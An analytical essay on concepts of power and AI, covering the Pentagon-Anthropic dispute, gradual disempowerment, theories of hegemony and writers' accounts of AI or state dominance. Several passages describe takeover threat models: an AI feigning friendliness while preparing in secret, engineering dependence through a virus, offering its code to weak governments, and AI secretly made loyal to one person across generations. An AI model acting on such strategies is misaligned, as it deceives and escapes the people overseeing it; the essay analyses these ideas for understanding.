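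The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that Claude was not easy to replace. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying the model, continued to negotiate after announcing the ban, and later discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. So Anthropic probably had some power as long as the Pentagon lacked an equally good alternative.

Supporters of the government have a stronger argument than the one about a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A supplier also has structural power because it trains the model and the customer cannot fully inspect what the model has learned, but this is true of every supplier of such models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model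 and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

The state had more structural power than Anthropic did. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered every Pentagon AI contract to include an "any lawful use" clause, which changed the terms for all suppliers, including those that had never argued with the department. The ban on contractors went further by making other companies choose between Anthropic and defence business. These measures also cost Anthropic far more than they cost the state. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The appeals court called this a "relatively contained" financial risk when it refused in April to suspend the designation.

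The state is made up of several institutions, and the two courts disagreed about the limits of one institution's authority. If the appeals court's ruling survives, future suppliers will bargain knowing that a refusal may lead to exclusion. They will have more room to refuse if the full court reverses the ruling.

### Gradual disempowerment

Anthropic's bargaining position depended on how much the Pentagon needed it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the human population as a whole. They argue that people could lose their influence over civilisation without any AI or any person trying to take it from them:

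1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have fewer ways to make them.
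4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Trouble spreads between institutions. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

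The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. This need takes several forms.

| What institutions need | How the need protects people | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Wages let people influence what companies make, and workers can strike | AI does the work more cheaply |
| Taxes | A government that taxes wages gains from having healthy, educated citizens | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages |
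| Soldiers, police and officials | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | AI takes over surveillance, weapons and administration |
| Consent | Governing is cheaper when people comply willingly | AI predicts unrest and helps to suppress it |

AI can gain structural power without anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fear falling behind one that lets AI decide. Each can have good reasons to hand a little more control to AI.

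Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but their share of influence shrinks, which is roughly what Bales calls disenfranchisement. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet their basic needs, which Bales would call incapacitation.

Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of elites and armies and pay less attention to everyone else. The comparison supports the argument, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Having to bargain with taxpayers may therefore matter more for winning political rights than for keeping them. But even Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its army, police and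 ministries, so its example is weak evidence about a state that doesn't need people for anything.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared the proceeds, as many people hope, this would protect people's incomes by making people depend on the state just when it needed them less.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument at best shows that most people would lose power to a few. It argues that workers may lose their wages, but humans will still own the companies and the AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. A small number of presidents and chief executives would also keep their formal powers. If honest AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose control, they should be able to agree to stop. It estimates that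 the disempowerment of all humans, despite a solution to the technical alignment problem, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal ownership of something after losing control of it. British tax officials, for example, still work in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends the money. But the history of the monarchy also supports the other side, because English kings noticed they were losing their powers and resisted. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. People who hold power usually fight to keep it, and a few very powerful people would have strong reasons to do so.

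The objection seems right about the people at the top, at least while their AI systems do what they ask. But people with no savings, no shares and no work that anyone needs would have lost most of their influence, whether or not other humans had gained power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since well-aligned AI could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans. The answer depends on whose wishes the AI follows. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry may protect the ministry's budget and survival rather than serve the public. And if people could not take the decisions back, Pettit would say that they still had a master, even if a kind one.

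Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the argument leaves out politics. The argument includes many feedback loops that make things worse and none that make them better, and describes a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. But people who expected to lose their jobs or rights would organise, and the expectation of advanced AI might cause major conflict before it arrived.

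Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition to wear it down. Jedlička's objection is strongest early, when people still have the means to resist. General strikes and mutinies work only while employers need workers and armies need soldiers. The gradual pace gives people time to respond, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also notes, but their ability to respond may shrink as the evidence becomes clearer.

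### Is it anyone's power?

Dahl's definition requires an actor, A, who gets someone else to do something. If thousands of companies and offices each replace a few people with AI for ordinary reasons, no actor gets humanity to do anything, so the result is not power over humanity in Dahl's sense. People have still lost power *to* influence their future, but it does not follow that anyone has gained it, just as fog that closes a road takes away a driver's ability to get home without giving it to anyone else.

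The owners of AI companies might benefit, but inferring from this alone that they have power would be the benefit fallacy. A better test is whether someone could have changed the outcome. Suppose the probability that a country will automate nearly all its jobs and public offices is 0.9. If a single company kept its human staff, it would lose its customers to rivals and the probability would stay at 0.9. If the governments of the leading countries agreed on limits, the probability might fall to 0.4. In this invented example, the company has no power over the outcome, while the governments together have a good deal, provided they can reach an agreement and enforce it.

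Guzzini explains why it matters whether we describe this as power. When we say that someone has power over an outcome, we imply that it could have been otherwise, and so we ask for a justification. If we call gradual disempowerment a mere trend, we excuse governments that could have acted together, but if we attribute it to the power of "the system", we may blame everyone, including a shop owner who had no real choice.

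The answer could also change over time. Suppose that citizens later voted to bring back human judges, and the company running the AI judges threatened to shut down the legal system, or the AI judges ruled the vote invalid. Someone would then have power over the citizens in Dahl's sense, even though nobody had needed such power to put AI judges in the courts.

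## Hegemony

If governments agreed to limit automation, no world police would enforce the agreement. Many scholars of international relations think the nearest substitute is a *hegemon*, a single predominant actor that leads the whole international order. They disagree about whether its leadership rests mainly on superior resources, the order it provides or the consent of those it leads. World Politics Review's *Hegemony Might Not Be All It's Cracked Up to Be* notes that people use "hegemony" both for leadership within an alliance and for centralised control within an empire.

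### Preponderance

Realists understand hegemony mainly in terms of resources. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin described a hegemonic system as one where a single powerful state controls or dominates the lesser ones. He meant relative control, since no state has ever completely controlled an international system. Gilpin thought that a hegemon relies day to day less on force than on *prestige*, its reputation for power. Weaker states give way because they expect to lose. Conflict becomes more likely when prestige no longer matches actual power, and a sudden lead in AI could cause such a mismatch. A rival that still believed in the old balance of power might then resist a leader it could not beat.

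Mearsheimer defines a hegemon more strictly, as the only great power in the system. In an essay for The National Interest, *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), he argues that states have no higher authority to call on if they are attacked, so the safest position is to be the hegemon. But he thinks no country can achieve this worldwide, because conquering distant great powers is very hard, especially across oceans, and nationalism makes it extremely difficult to occupy even a minor hostile country. A state can at most hope to dominate its own region. By his count, only the United States has done so in modern times, while five other great powers, from Napoleonic France to the Soviet Union, tried and failed. Christopher Layne objects that if oceans stop the United States from dominating other regions, they should also stop other states from threatening the United States in its own.

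In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer allows one exception, a state with clear-cut nuclear superiority. Such a state could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation and would be the only great power left. Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to provide such superiority, so on Mearsheimer's theory a successful disarming strike would produce a global hegemon. But that hegemon would still face nationalism in every country it tried to occupy. Robot soldiers and automated surveillance might make occupation easier, but that is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence.

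### Leadership

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. Every country gains from open markets and emergency lending, whether or not it helps to provide them, so each is tempted to leave the task to others. A hegemon is large enough to gain from providing them even if no other country helps. This argument became known as hegemonic stability theory. The theory overlaps with realism, and *Neorealist and Neo-Gramscian Hegemony in International Relations and Conflict Resolution* (Özçelik, 2005) treats it as a neorealist theory.

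John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a leader can make its power acceptable by limiting it. After 1945 the United States worked through alliances and institutions that gave weaker states a voice and made its behaviour more predictable. In return, those states accepted its leadership. The United States also gained an order that might continue to serve it after its superiority had faded. A state that expected its lead in AI to be permanent would not have this motive for restraint.

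### Consent

Gramsci used "hegemony" to mean the way a ruling class leads other classes by getting them to see its interests as their own. The ruling class has to make real concessions to them, and it keeps force in reserve for those who refuse to follow.

The Canadian scholar Robert Cox applied this idea to world politics in the early 1980s. For Cox, a dominant state is hegemonic only if ideas and institutions also lead most other states to find the world order compatible with their interests. He thought that Britain led such an order from about 1845 to 1875 and the United States from 1945 to about 1965, but that no state did in the seventy years between.

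Suppose one country owns most of the world's compute. Mearsheimer would call it a hegemon if no other state could put up a serious fight against it. Ikenberry would ask whether it had joined institutions that could constrain it. Cox would ask whether engineers and officials elsewhere had come to regard its way of building AI as the normal way.

### Empires and singletons

An empire governs other territories directly, whereas a hegemon leaves other governments formally independent. Bostrom's term *singleton* means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy. That agency could be a dictatorship, an AI or a democratic world government.

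| Order | Who makes the final decisions? | Must others accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemony as preponderance | Each state, but none can defeat the hegemon | No |
| Hegemony as leadership | Each state, within rules that also bind the leader | Yes, mainly because they benefit |
| Hegemony as consent | Each state, but most share the leader's ideas | Yes, with force in reserve |
| Empire | The imperial government | No |
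| Singleton | One agency for the whole world | Not necessarily |

A hegemon can therefore fall well short of a singleton. The United States had no equal in 1998, but it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. A singleton could arise from a decisive strategic advantage, but it could also arise without domination, for example by treaty.

### Does a large lead prevent balancing?

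Balancing theory predicts that other states will resist a state that becomes too strong. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. Both are burdensome, and each state would rather leave the balancing to others.

No great coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), argued that a world with one superpower could be both durable and peaceful. He reasoned that the American lead was so large that a challenger would suffer greatly and still lose, so other states were better off cooperating. Nuno Monteiro's article *Unrest Assured* quotes Wohlforth's forecast that no state was likely to match the United States in any underlying element of power for "many decades". Mearsheimer,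 however, thinks the period with only one great power ended in 2017, after 26 years. China had caught up mainly through its own growth, without a grand alliance.

In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argues that the United States can keep its military lead only if it stays engaged abroad and accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. He expects this strategy to involve frequent wars. The dominance doctrine recommends nearly the opposite of accommodation, since it holds that the leader should use its advantage to stop every other AI programme. Rivals who expected this would have good reason to resist while they still could.

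Balancing theory and Wohlforth's reply can both be right, because balancing may work against a moderate lead and become futile against a very large one. How fast the lead grows then matters as much as its size. In an invented example, a leader has 100 units of strength and three rivals have 60 each. An alliance of the rivals loses a third of its combined strength to poor coordination, but that still leaves 120, enough to balance the leader. If the alliance takes two years to form, and each year the leader's strength doubles while the rivals' grows by half, the leader reaches 400 and the alliance only 270, after the same coordination loss.

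### How rivals could respond to a rapid AI lead

Rivals can respond to a lead only if they notice it. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems.

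Rivals who do notice could form an alliance and pool their chips and engineers. This takes time, and export controls would leave them with fewer chips to pool.

Rivals could also steal the leader's models. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A rival would still need enough chips to run a stolen model, and if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, the copy would soon be out of date. But the rival could also use the copy to improve its own systems, so theft might keep it close behind the leader even if it never caught up.

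The last option is to attack before the lead becomes decisive. States have often fought preventive wars, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt they would do so here. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop the leader's programme, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. An attack would become more likely if the leader's AI were visibly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Competition over AI could also turn a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, into a war.

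The leader therefore has a strong reason to hide its progress, since rivals are most likely to attack when they can see it. But secrecy is also dangerous, because rivals who cannot see the leader's progress may overestimate it.

### From anarchy to hierarchy

In international relations, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states, not disorder. Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI in a 2019 chapter on global hegemony. Drawing on that chapter, Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. If the AI escaped human control, it might take that place instead.

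They also find that arguments about power-seeking AI resemble realist arguments about states. Humans might fear that an AI was about to gain an advantage over them, while the AI expected humans to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. An AI might also exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Balancing would then help the AI, because a weak state might welcome it as an ally against a strong one.

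Realism supports the first half of this argument better than the second. It explains why states or AI systems might compete for the top position, but winning that position does not make everyone else obey. An AI that can copy itself across the internet would avoid Mearsheimer's problem of distance but not the problem of nationalism, since people who resist foreign rulers might resist a machine at least as strongly.

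### Could the leader promise restraint?

A country leading in AI might avoid a preventive war by convincing its rivals that they would be safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning to use an AI advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. They are not at all sure one is possible, but fear of one could be enough to cause a war.

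Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The *power shift problem* is that penalties that restrain a state today may matter little once it has overwhelming power. A large fine, for example, could be trivial for a state whose economy AI had transformed. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. A new president may not share the old one's aims, and the prospect of dominance may corrupt leaders who made the promise sincerely.

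Patell and Guest use a simple game to show how large the penalty for breaking a promise would have to be. An aggressive leader would gain *V* by trampling a rival and lose *m* by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 1,000 and *m*, the damage to its reputation, is 100, it still gains 900 by breaking the promise.

Spending money in advance to show good faith does not solve the problem. If the leader has already spent 100, that money is gone whatever it does next, so trampling still leaves it 1,000 better off than restraint. An aggressive leader would also pay the 100 to avoid being attacked while still vulnerable, so rivals cannot infer from the payment which kind of leader they face.

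The remedies that Patell and Guest consider range from ordinary policy to devices that nobody has yet built.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and more oversight by Congress | Leaders who broke the promise would lose support | Voters may not punish a betrayal that benefits them |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules that AI models follow | Models would refuse to help trample other countries | Users can often get around refusals, and rivals could not easily check |
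| Escrow | The United States would keep AI chips in a country it did not control, use them remotely and forfeit them if it broke its promise | The chips may be worth too little, or the United States might seize them back |
| Active shields | Weapons would work only after an enemy attack | They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and either side might fool their sensors |
| Automatic degradation | A detected American first strike would disable key American assets, such as military data centres | A false alarm could be disastrous |

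Escrow and automatic degradation address the power shift problem directly, because they can in principle raise *m* above *V*. Active shields address both problems, since a new president with worse intentions would inherit the same restricted weapons. But Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. The second remedy also conflicts with current policy, because the Pentagon's demand that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" is hard to reconcile with a model that protects another country's sovereignty by refusing orders.

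Restraint looks more practical if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would get it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival sees a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to trample the rival. The risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If modest measures cut the last figure to 20%, the risk falls to 3%, which might be low enough that the rival would not attack. If the rival is certain of the first two points, the same measures only reduce the risk from 40% to 20%. A promise of restraint is therefore easiest to make early, before anyone knows whether it will matter. It may also only need to hold until other countries catch up.

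### What American officials mean by "AI dominance"

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan described a race for global dominance in AI and predicted that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It also proposed exporting American chips, models and software to allies. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as later proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and everyone else.

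A country could have the best AI companies (dominance in AI) without being able to make other countries obey it (dominance through AI). The Action Plan is mostly about the first, while the dominance doctrine is about the second.

Realism is the closest of the three theories of hegemony to the official language, which treats having the most resources as the source of all the other benefits. The plans for exports and standards draw partly on the leadership theory, but they omit what Ikenberry thought made leadership acceptable. Allies would receive American technology but have no say in how the United States uses its own. If foreign engineers came to treat American systems as the natural way to do things, Cox might see the beginnings of hegemony by consent, but the plans rely on adoption and do not explain how it would lead to consent.

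Policy has not consistently followed the realist view either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Supplying a main rival makes little sense for a government seeking preponderance but could help one seeking market share, which suggests that at least some officials have commercial leadership in mind rather than world domination.

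Foreign governments may interpret the phrase less mildly. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers, who treated a private company's success as evidence of American state power after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep talking about a race.

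### Could an AI be a hegemon?

By Mearsheimer's definition, an AI could be a hegemon if a great power did not have to be a state. It would need enough military strength that nobody could seriously resist it, but it would not need anyone's approval.

The other two theories are more demanding, because leadership and consent are relations with those who are led. An AI might provide useful order, for example by monitoring arms control agreements, which Rendall and colleagues list among the possible benefits of advanced AI. States might come to rely on it and accept its rulings. But to lead in Ikenberry's sense, it would also have to bind itself in a way that others could check. It would face the same two problems as Patell and Guest's leader. The type shift problem might be worse for an AI, because a developer could retrain it or it could design a successor with different aims.

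The extinction doctrine does not predict hegemony in either Gramsci's sense or Gilpin's. Hegemony in Gramsci's sense would require people to see the AI's interests as compatible with their own, partly because it had made real concessions to them. An AI that manufactured agreement by deceiving everyone would appear to have their consent, but it would have made no such concessions. An AI that hid its power completely could not have prestige in Gilpin's sense, because people cannot defer to a reputation they don't know about. Both kinds of hegemony also require people to lead, so neither could exist after an AI had killed everyone.

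### "AIgemony"

Bahrami proposes the word "AIgemony" for a form of hegemony that arises when people and AI systems influence each other's actions. It gives certain individuals the privilege of shaping "dominant narratives", which are stories that make an unequal order seem natural. Bahrami's example is the American Dream, the belief that anyone can succeed through hard work, which is most realistic for people who already have advantages.

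Bahrami intends AIgemony to combine Gramsci's view, in which a ruling group leads, with that of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, in which power is spread throughout society and belongs to no one group. Bahrami also thinks AIgemony is unstable and does not automatically benefit the ruling elite, because people can use the same AI tools to check facts and challenge the dominant story.

Some of the contrasts Bahrami draws between AIgemony and older hegemony are weak. Bahrami says that AIgemony is hidden, while people could recognise and resist older forms. But Bahrami also defines traditional hegemony as a set of ideas that prevents people from seeing power at work, which makes it hidden too.

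Personalisation is more plausibly new. Older hegemony relied on a common sense that a whole society shared, whereas AI can tell each person a different story. It is unclear whether this would strengthen hegemony. People who compared their stories might notice the differences, and a society without a shared common sense may be harder to lead. The persuasion experiments on British political issues also give little support to the idea, since personal information about the listener barely made the AI more persuasive.

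"AIgemony" is therefore most useful as a name for the hypothesis that elites use AI to win consent, which Gramsci's concept already largely covers. Bahrami treats dominant human groups as the main force behind it, so the term does not describe an AI that rules independently. To justify the new word, researchers would have to find AI systems making an unequal order seem natural to people when no group had promoted that belief and older institutions, such as schools and newspapers, had not already taught it.

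## Which notions of power the dominance arguments rely on

Most writers who predict that AI, or whoever controls it, will dominate the world do not say what they mean by power. To work out their meaning, it helps to ask who would have power over whom, on what matters, and by what means, and whether power means a stock of resources or control over outcomes. The answers differ a good deal, even among writers who use the phrase "decisive strategic advantage".

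### When the AI wins

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and expects humanity's fate to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. This is closer to what Guzzini calls unintended power than to power in Dahl's sense, since people who clear forests usually want timber or farmland and have no plans for the gorillas. Dahl's sense doesn't apply because people rarely try to get gorillas to do anything.

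Bostrom's account of how an AI might take over relies instead on the AI's abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Most of these are kinds of "power to". Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. Few people would doubt that an AI with all six could take over, so the argument depends on whether any AI could get that far ahead.

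Bostrom thinks one superpower could lead to others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. Intelligence would then be highly fungible within the AI, but the AI might still find it hard to exchange it for things that people control, such as legal authority.

Bostrom also thinks human intelligence is already enough for an agent to take over much of the accessible universe, if the agent is patient, careful about risks and has no opponents. By this standard humanity has vast "power to", yet nobody rules the world, because everyone who might want to has opponents. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI deals with its opponents by preparing in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then acting openly, perhaps by killing humans at the outset.

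The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans far more powerful than other animals. Davis replies that brain size had already increased much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. A superintelligent AI might therefore be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse.

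*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats power as victory in a contest. It argues that humanity would by default lose control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The chapter on the conflict is called "We'd Lose", and the questions listed in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* include how AI could beat humanity in a fight.

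The book's main story, however, involves dependence as well as fighting. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a superintelligent AI that releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures. In Strange's terms, the AI gains structural power over security and knowledge, because it decides who gets protection and under what conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as only one possible scenario. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

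Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no cleverer than humans could defeat humanity, because they could quickly rival it in population and resources. It compares them to a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet. The argument relies on the realists' notion of power as resources. But a rival with equal resources might only reach a stalemate with humanity. To predict that the AIs would win, one also has to argue that they would coordinate better or take humans by surprise.

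### When a state wins

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI improves very quickly. In both passages, power means one state's power over others, mainly through weapons.

Aschenbrenner proposes a narrow use for this power. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on AI development, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of their affairs. The United States would be able to destroy any rival's armed forces, but it would use this advantage only to secure those limits. That would fall well short of what Bostrom calls complete world domination, unless the United States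 broke its promise.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could discover a "superweapon" that gives one state a "strategic monopoly". Amadori and colleagues quote its claim that such a state could "reshape world affairs on its own terms". AI surveillance might also make a totalitarian government unshakable, but this is power over its own citizens rather than other states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to respond with hostile countermeasures before any state has a strategic monopoly, so they do not recommend pursuing one and instead propose a "Multipolar Strategy" of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment.

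*Superintelligence Strategy* also compares the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Readers of Bostrom had already argued about this comparison in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One called the Spanish conquests an example of a decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men with better technology twice defeated an empire. Others replied that the Spanish had also spread diseases to which they were immune, and that many local rebels had joined them.

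The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have human allies too. An AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them, and "when the dust settles, somehow the AGI is in charge". This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would have to fight all of humanity alone. But in that scenario the AI would win partly with other people's power, and would then have to take control from its allies. Kokotajlo doesn't explain how it would do this.

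### When a few people win

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how AI could produce obedience. Even dictators currently need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. If AI systems loyal only to the ruler replaced these people, the ruler would no longer need anyone's support. This would be what Weber called imperative control, but with machines obeying instead of people.

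The ruler might get such systems by openly demanding that military AI put the head of state's orders first. Or the head of an AI company might make one generation of AI systems secretly loyal to him or her and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next, until armed forces deployed one. A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into military robots.

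Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could perhaps run one to ten billion copies of a human-level AI, if AI systems by then need no more computing than a human brain. If each copy worked five times as many hours as a person, together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. But the argument does not depend on numbers this large. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene. In such cases, power depends less on the total number of troops than on what the rest of the army expects to happen.

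Forethought says much less about how a coup in one country could lead to control of the world. It suggests that very rapid progress might give the leading country extreme dominance over all others, so whoever seized that country could take control of the world. The argument about coups therefore relies on the dominance doctrine for its last step. Hadshar is more cautious in *Extreme power concentration*, because no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no institution makes all the important decisions. Someone who seized one government may therefore still be far from ruling the world.

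Hadshar also distinguishes "the power to get stuff done" from political power, which few writers on the subject do. Having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions. A group would still have to seize those institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or confuse people too much for them to defend their own interests.

In an imaginary example, executives of a company, Apex AI, sit on an American council that oversees AI. By 2035 they could take over the council by force, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of its proposals and filter what the other members read. They exercise the second face of power, as does the AI that drafts the transport ministry's options paper.

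Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They borrow this from Weber but leave out his requirement of a social relationship, and "including" allows for cases where nobody resists. Their definition therefore covers someone who cures a disease as well as someone who conquers a country. Gaining power in this sense need not disempower anyone, and their definition of *extreme AI-driven power concentration* makes disempowerment a separate condition. AI must enable one or a few actors to gain power, those actors must severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

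Stead and Hobbs add that the power causes harm only when it is exercised. Pettit would disagree, since he thinks people already lose their freedom when someone could interfere with them at will.

### What would count as dominance?

| Work | Who has power over whom? | On what matters? | By what means? | Resources or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | An AI over humanity | Everything, including the far future | Six superpowers, secrecy, force | Advantages large enough to control outcomes |
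| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | An AI over humanity | Survival | Superior technology, dependence | Outcomes |
| Situational Awareness | A leading state over its rivals | Mainly their AI programmes | Weapons, then a deal | Resources |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A state over other states and its own citizens | World affairs; domestic obedience | A superweapon; surveillance | Resources that bring control of outcomes |
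| Forethought | A few people over a state, then perhaps the world | Government | Loyal AI workers and soldiers | Obedience, then outcomes |
| Stead and Hobbs | One or a few actors over most people | Political, economic, military and intellectual life | Unequal access to AI and its benefits | Outcomes |

An event could confirm one of these predictions and not the others. If an American president used a robot army to take over the United States but could not control China, Forethought's warning about coups would have come true without anyone dominating the world. If an AI killed everyone and broke down soon afterwards, Yudkowsky and Soares would have been right about humanity's fate, but the AI would not have dominated for long.

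### Rival definitions of a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by the advantages an actor has, which must be sufficient for world domination. Patell and Guest use a definition from an unpublished manuscript by Coates, which instead requires that the actor can achieve its preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely.

Showing that an actor has an advantage in Bostrom's sense would require a list of its capabilities and good reasons to think no opponent could stop it. The list alone would not be enough, because whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The evidence would therefore have to cover the opponents' AI, their possible alliances and their ability to retaliate. It might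 come from war games, tests of individual weapons and intelligence about rivals, although none would be as convincing as an actual victory.

Showing that someone meets Coates's definition requires broader evidence. Winning a war would show control of the military lever but not of trade, finance or diplomacy. The definition also requires evidence about the future. Nobody can observe that, so the best substitute would be evidence about what could end the dominant position, such as a rival catching up, a revolt at home or an AI that stopped obeying. Patell and Guest report that Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to bring such an advantage, because the technical conditions are so demanding.

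The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s shows how the definitions can differ. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If the first commenter was right, the United States had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense and chose not to use it. To have one in Coates's sense, it would also have had to be able to stop every other country from ever building a bomb, and to get its way on matters that could not be settled by bombing.

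Patell and Guest sometimes depart from Coates's definition. They suggest that rivals might expect an American decisive advantage to be temporary, but a decisive advantage can be temporary under Bostrom's definition and not under Coates's. The difference matters to a government considering a preventive war, since it might be willing to wait out a temporary advantage.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds willingness to the definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. A biological weapon that could kill 99% of humanity might give this advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy that would never use it. The definition also covers the joint leaders of an enforceable treaty that put AI development under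 a single international project, although few people would call that world domination.

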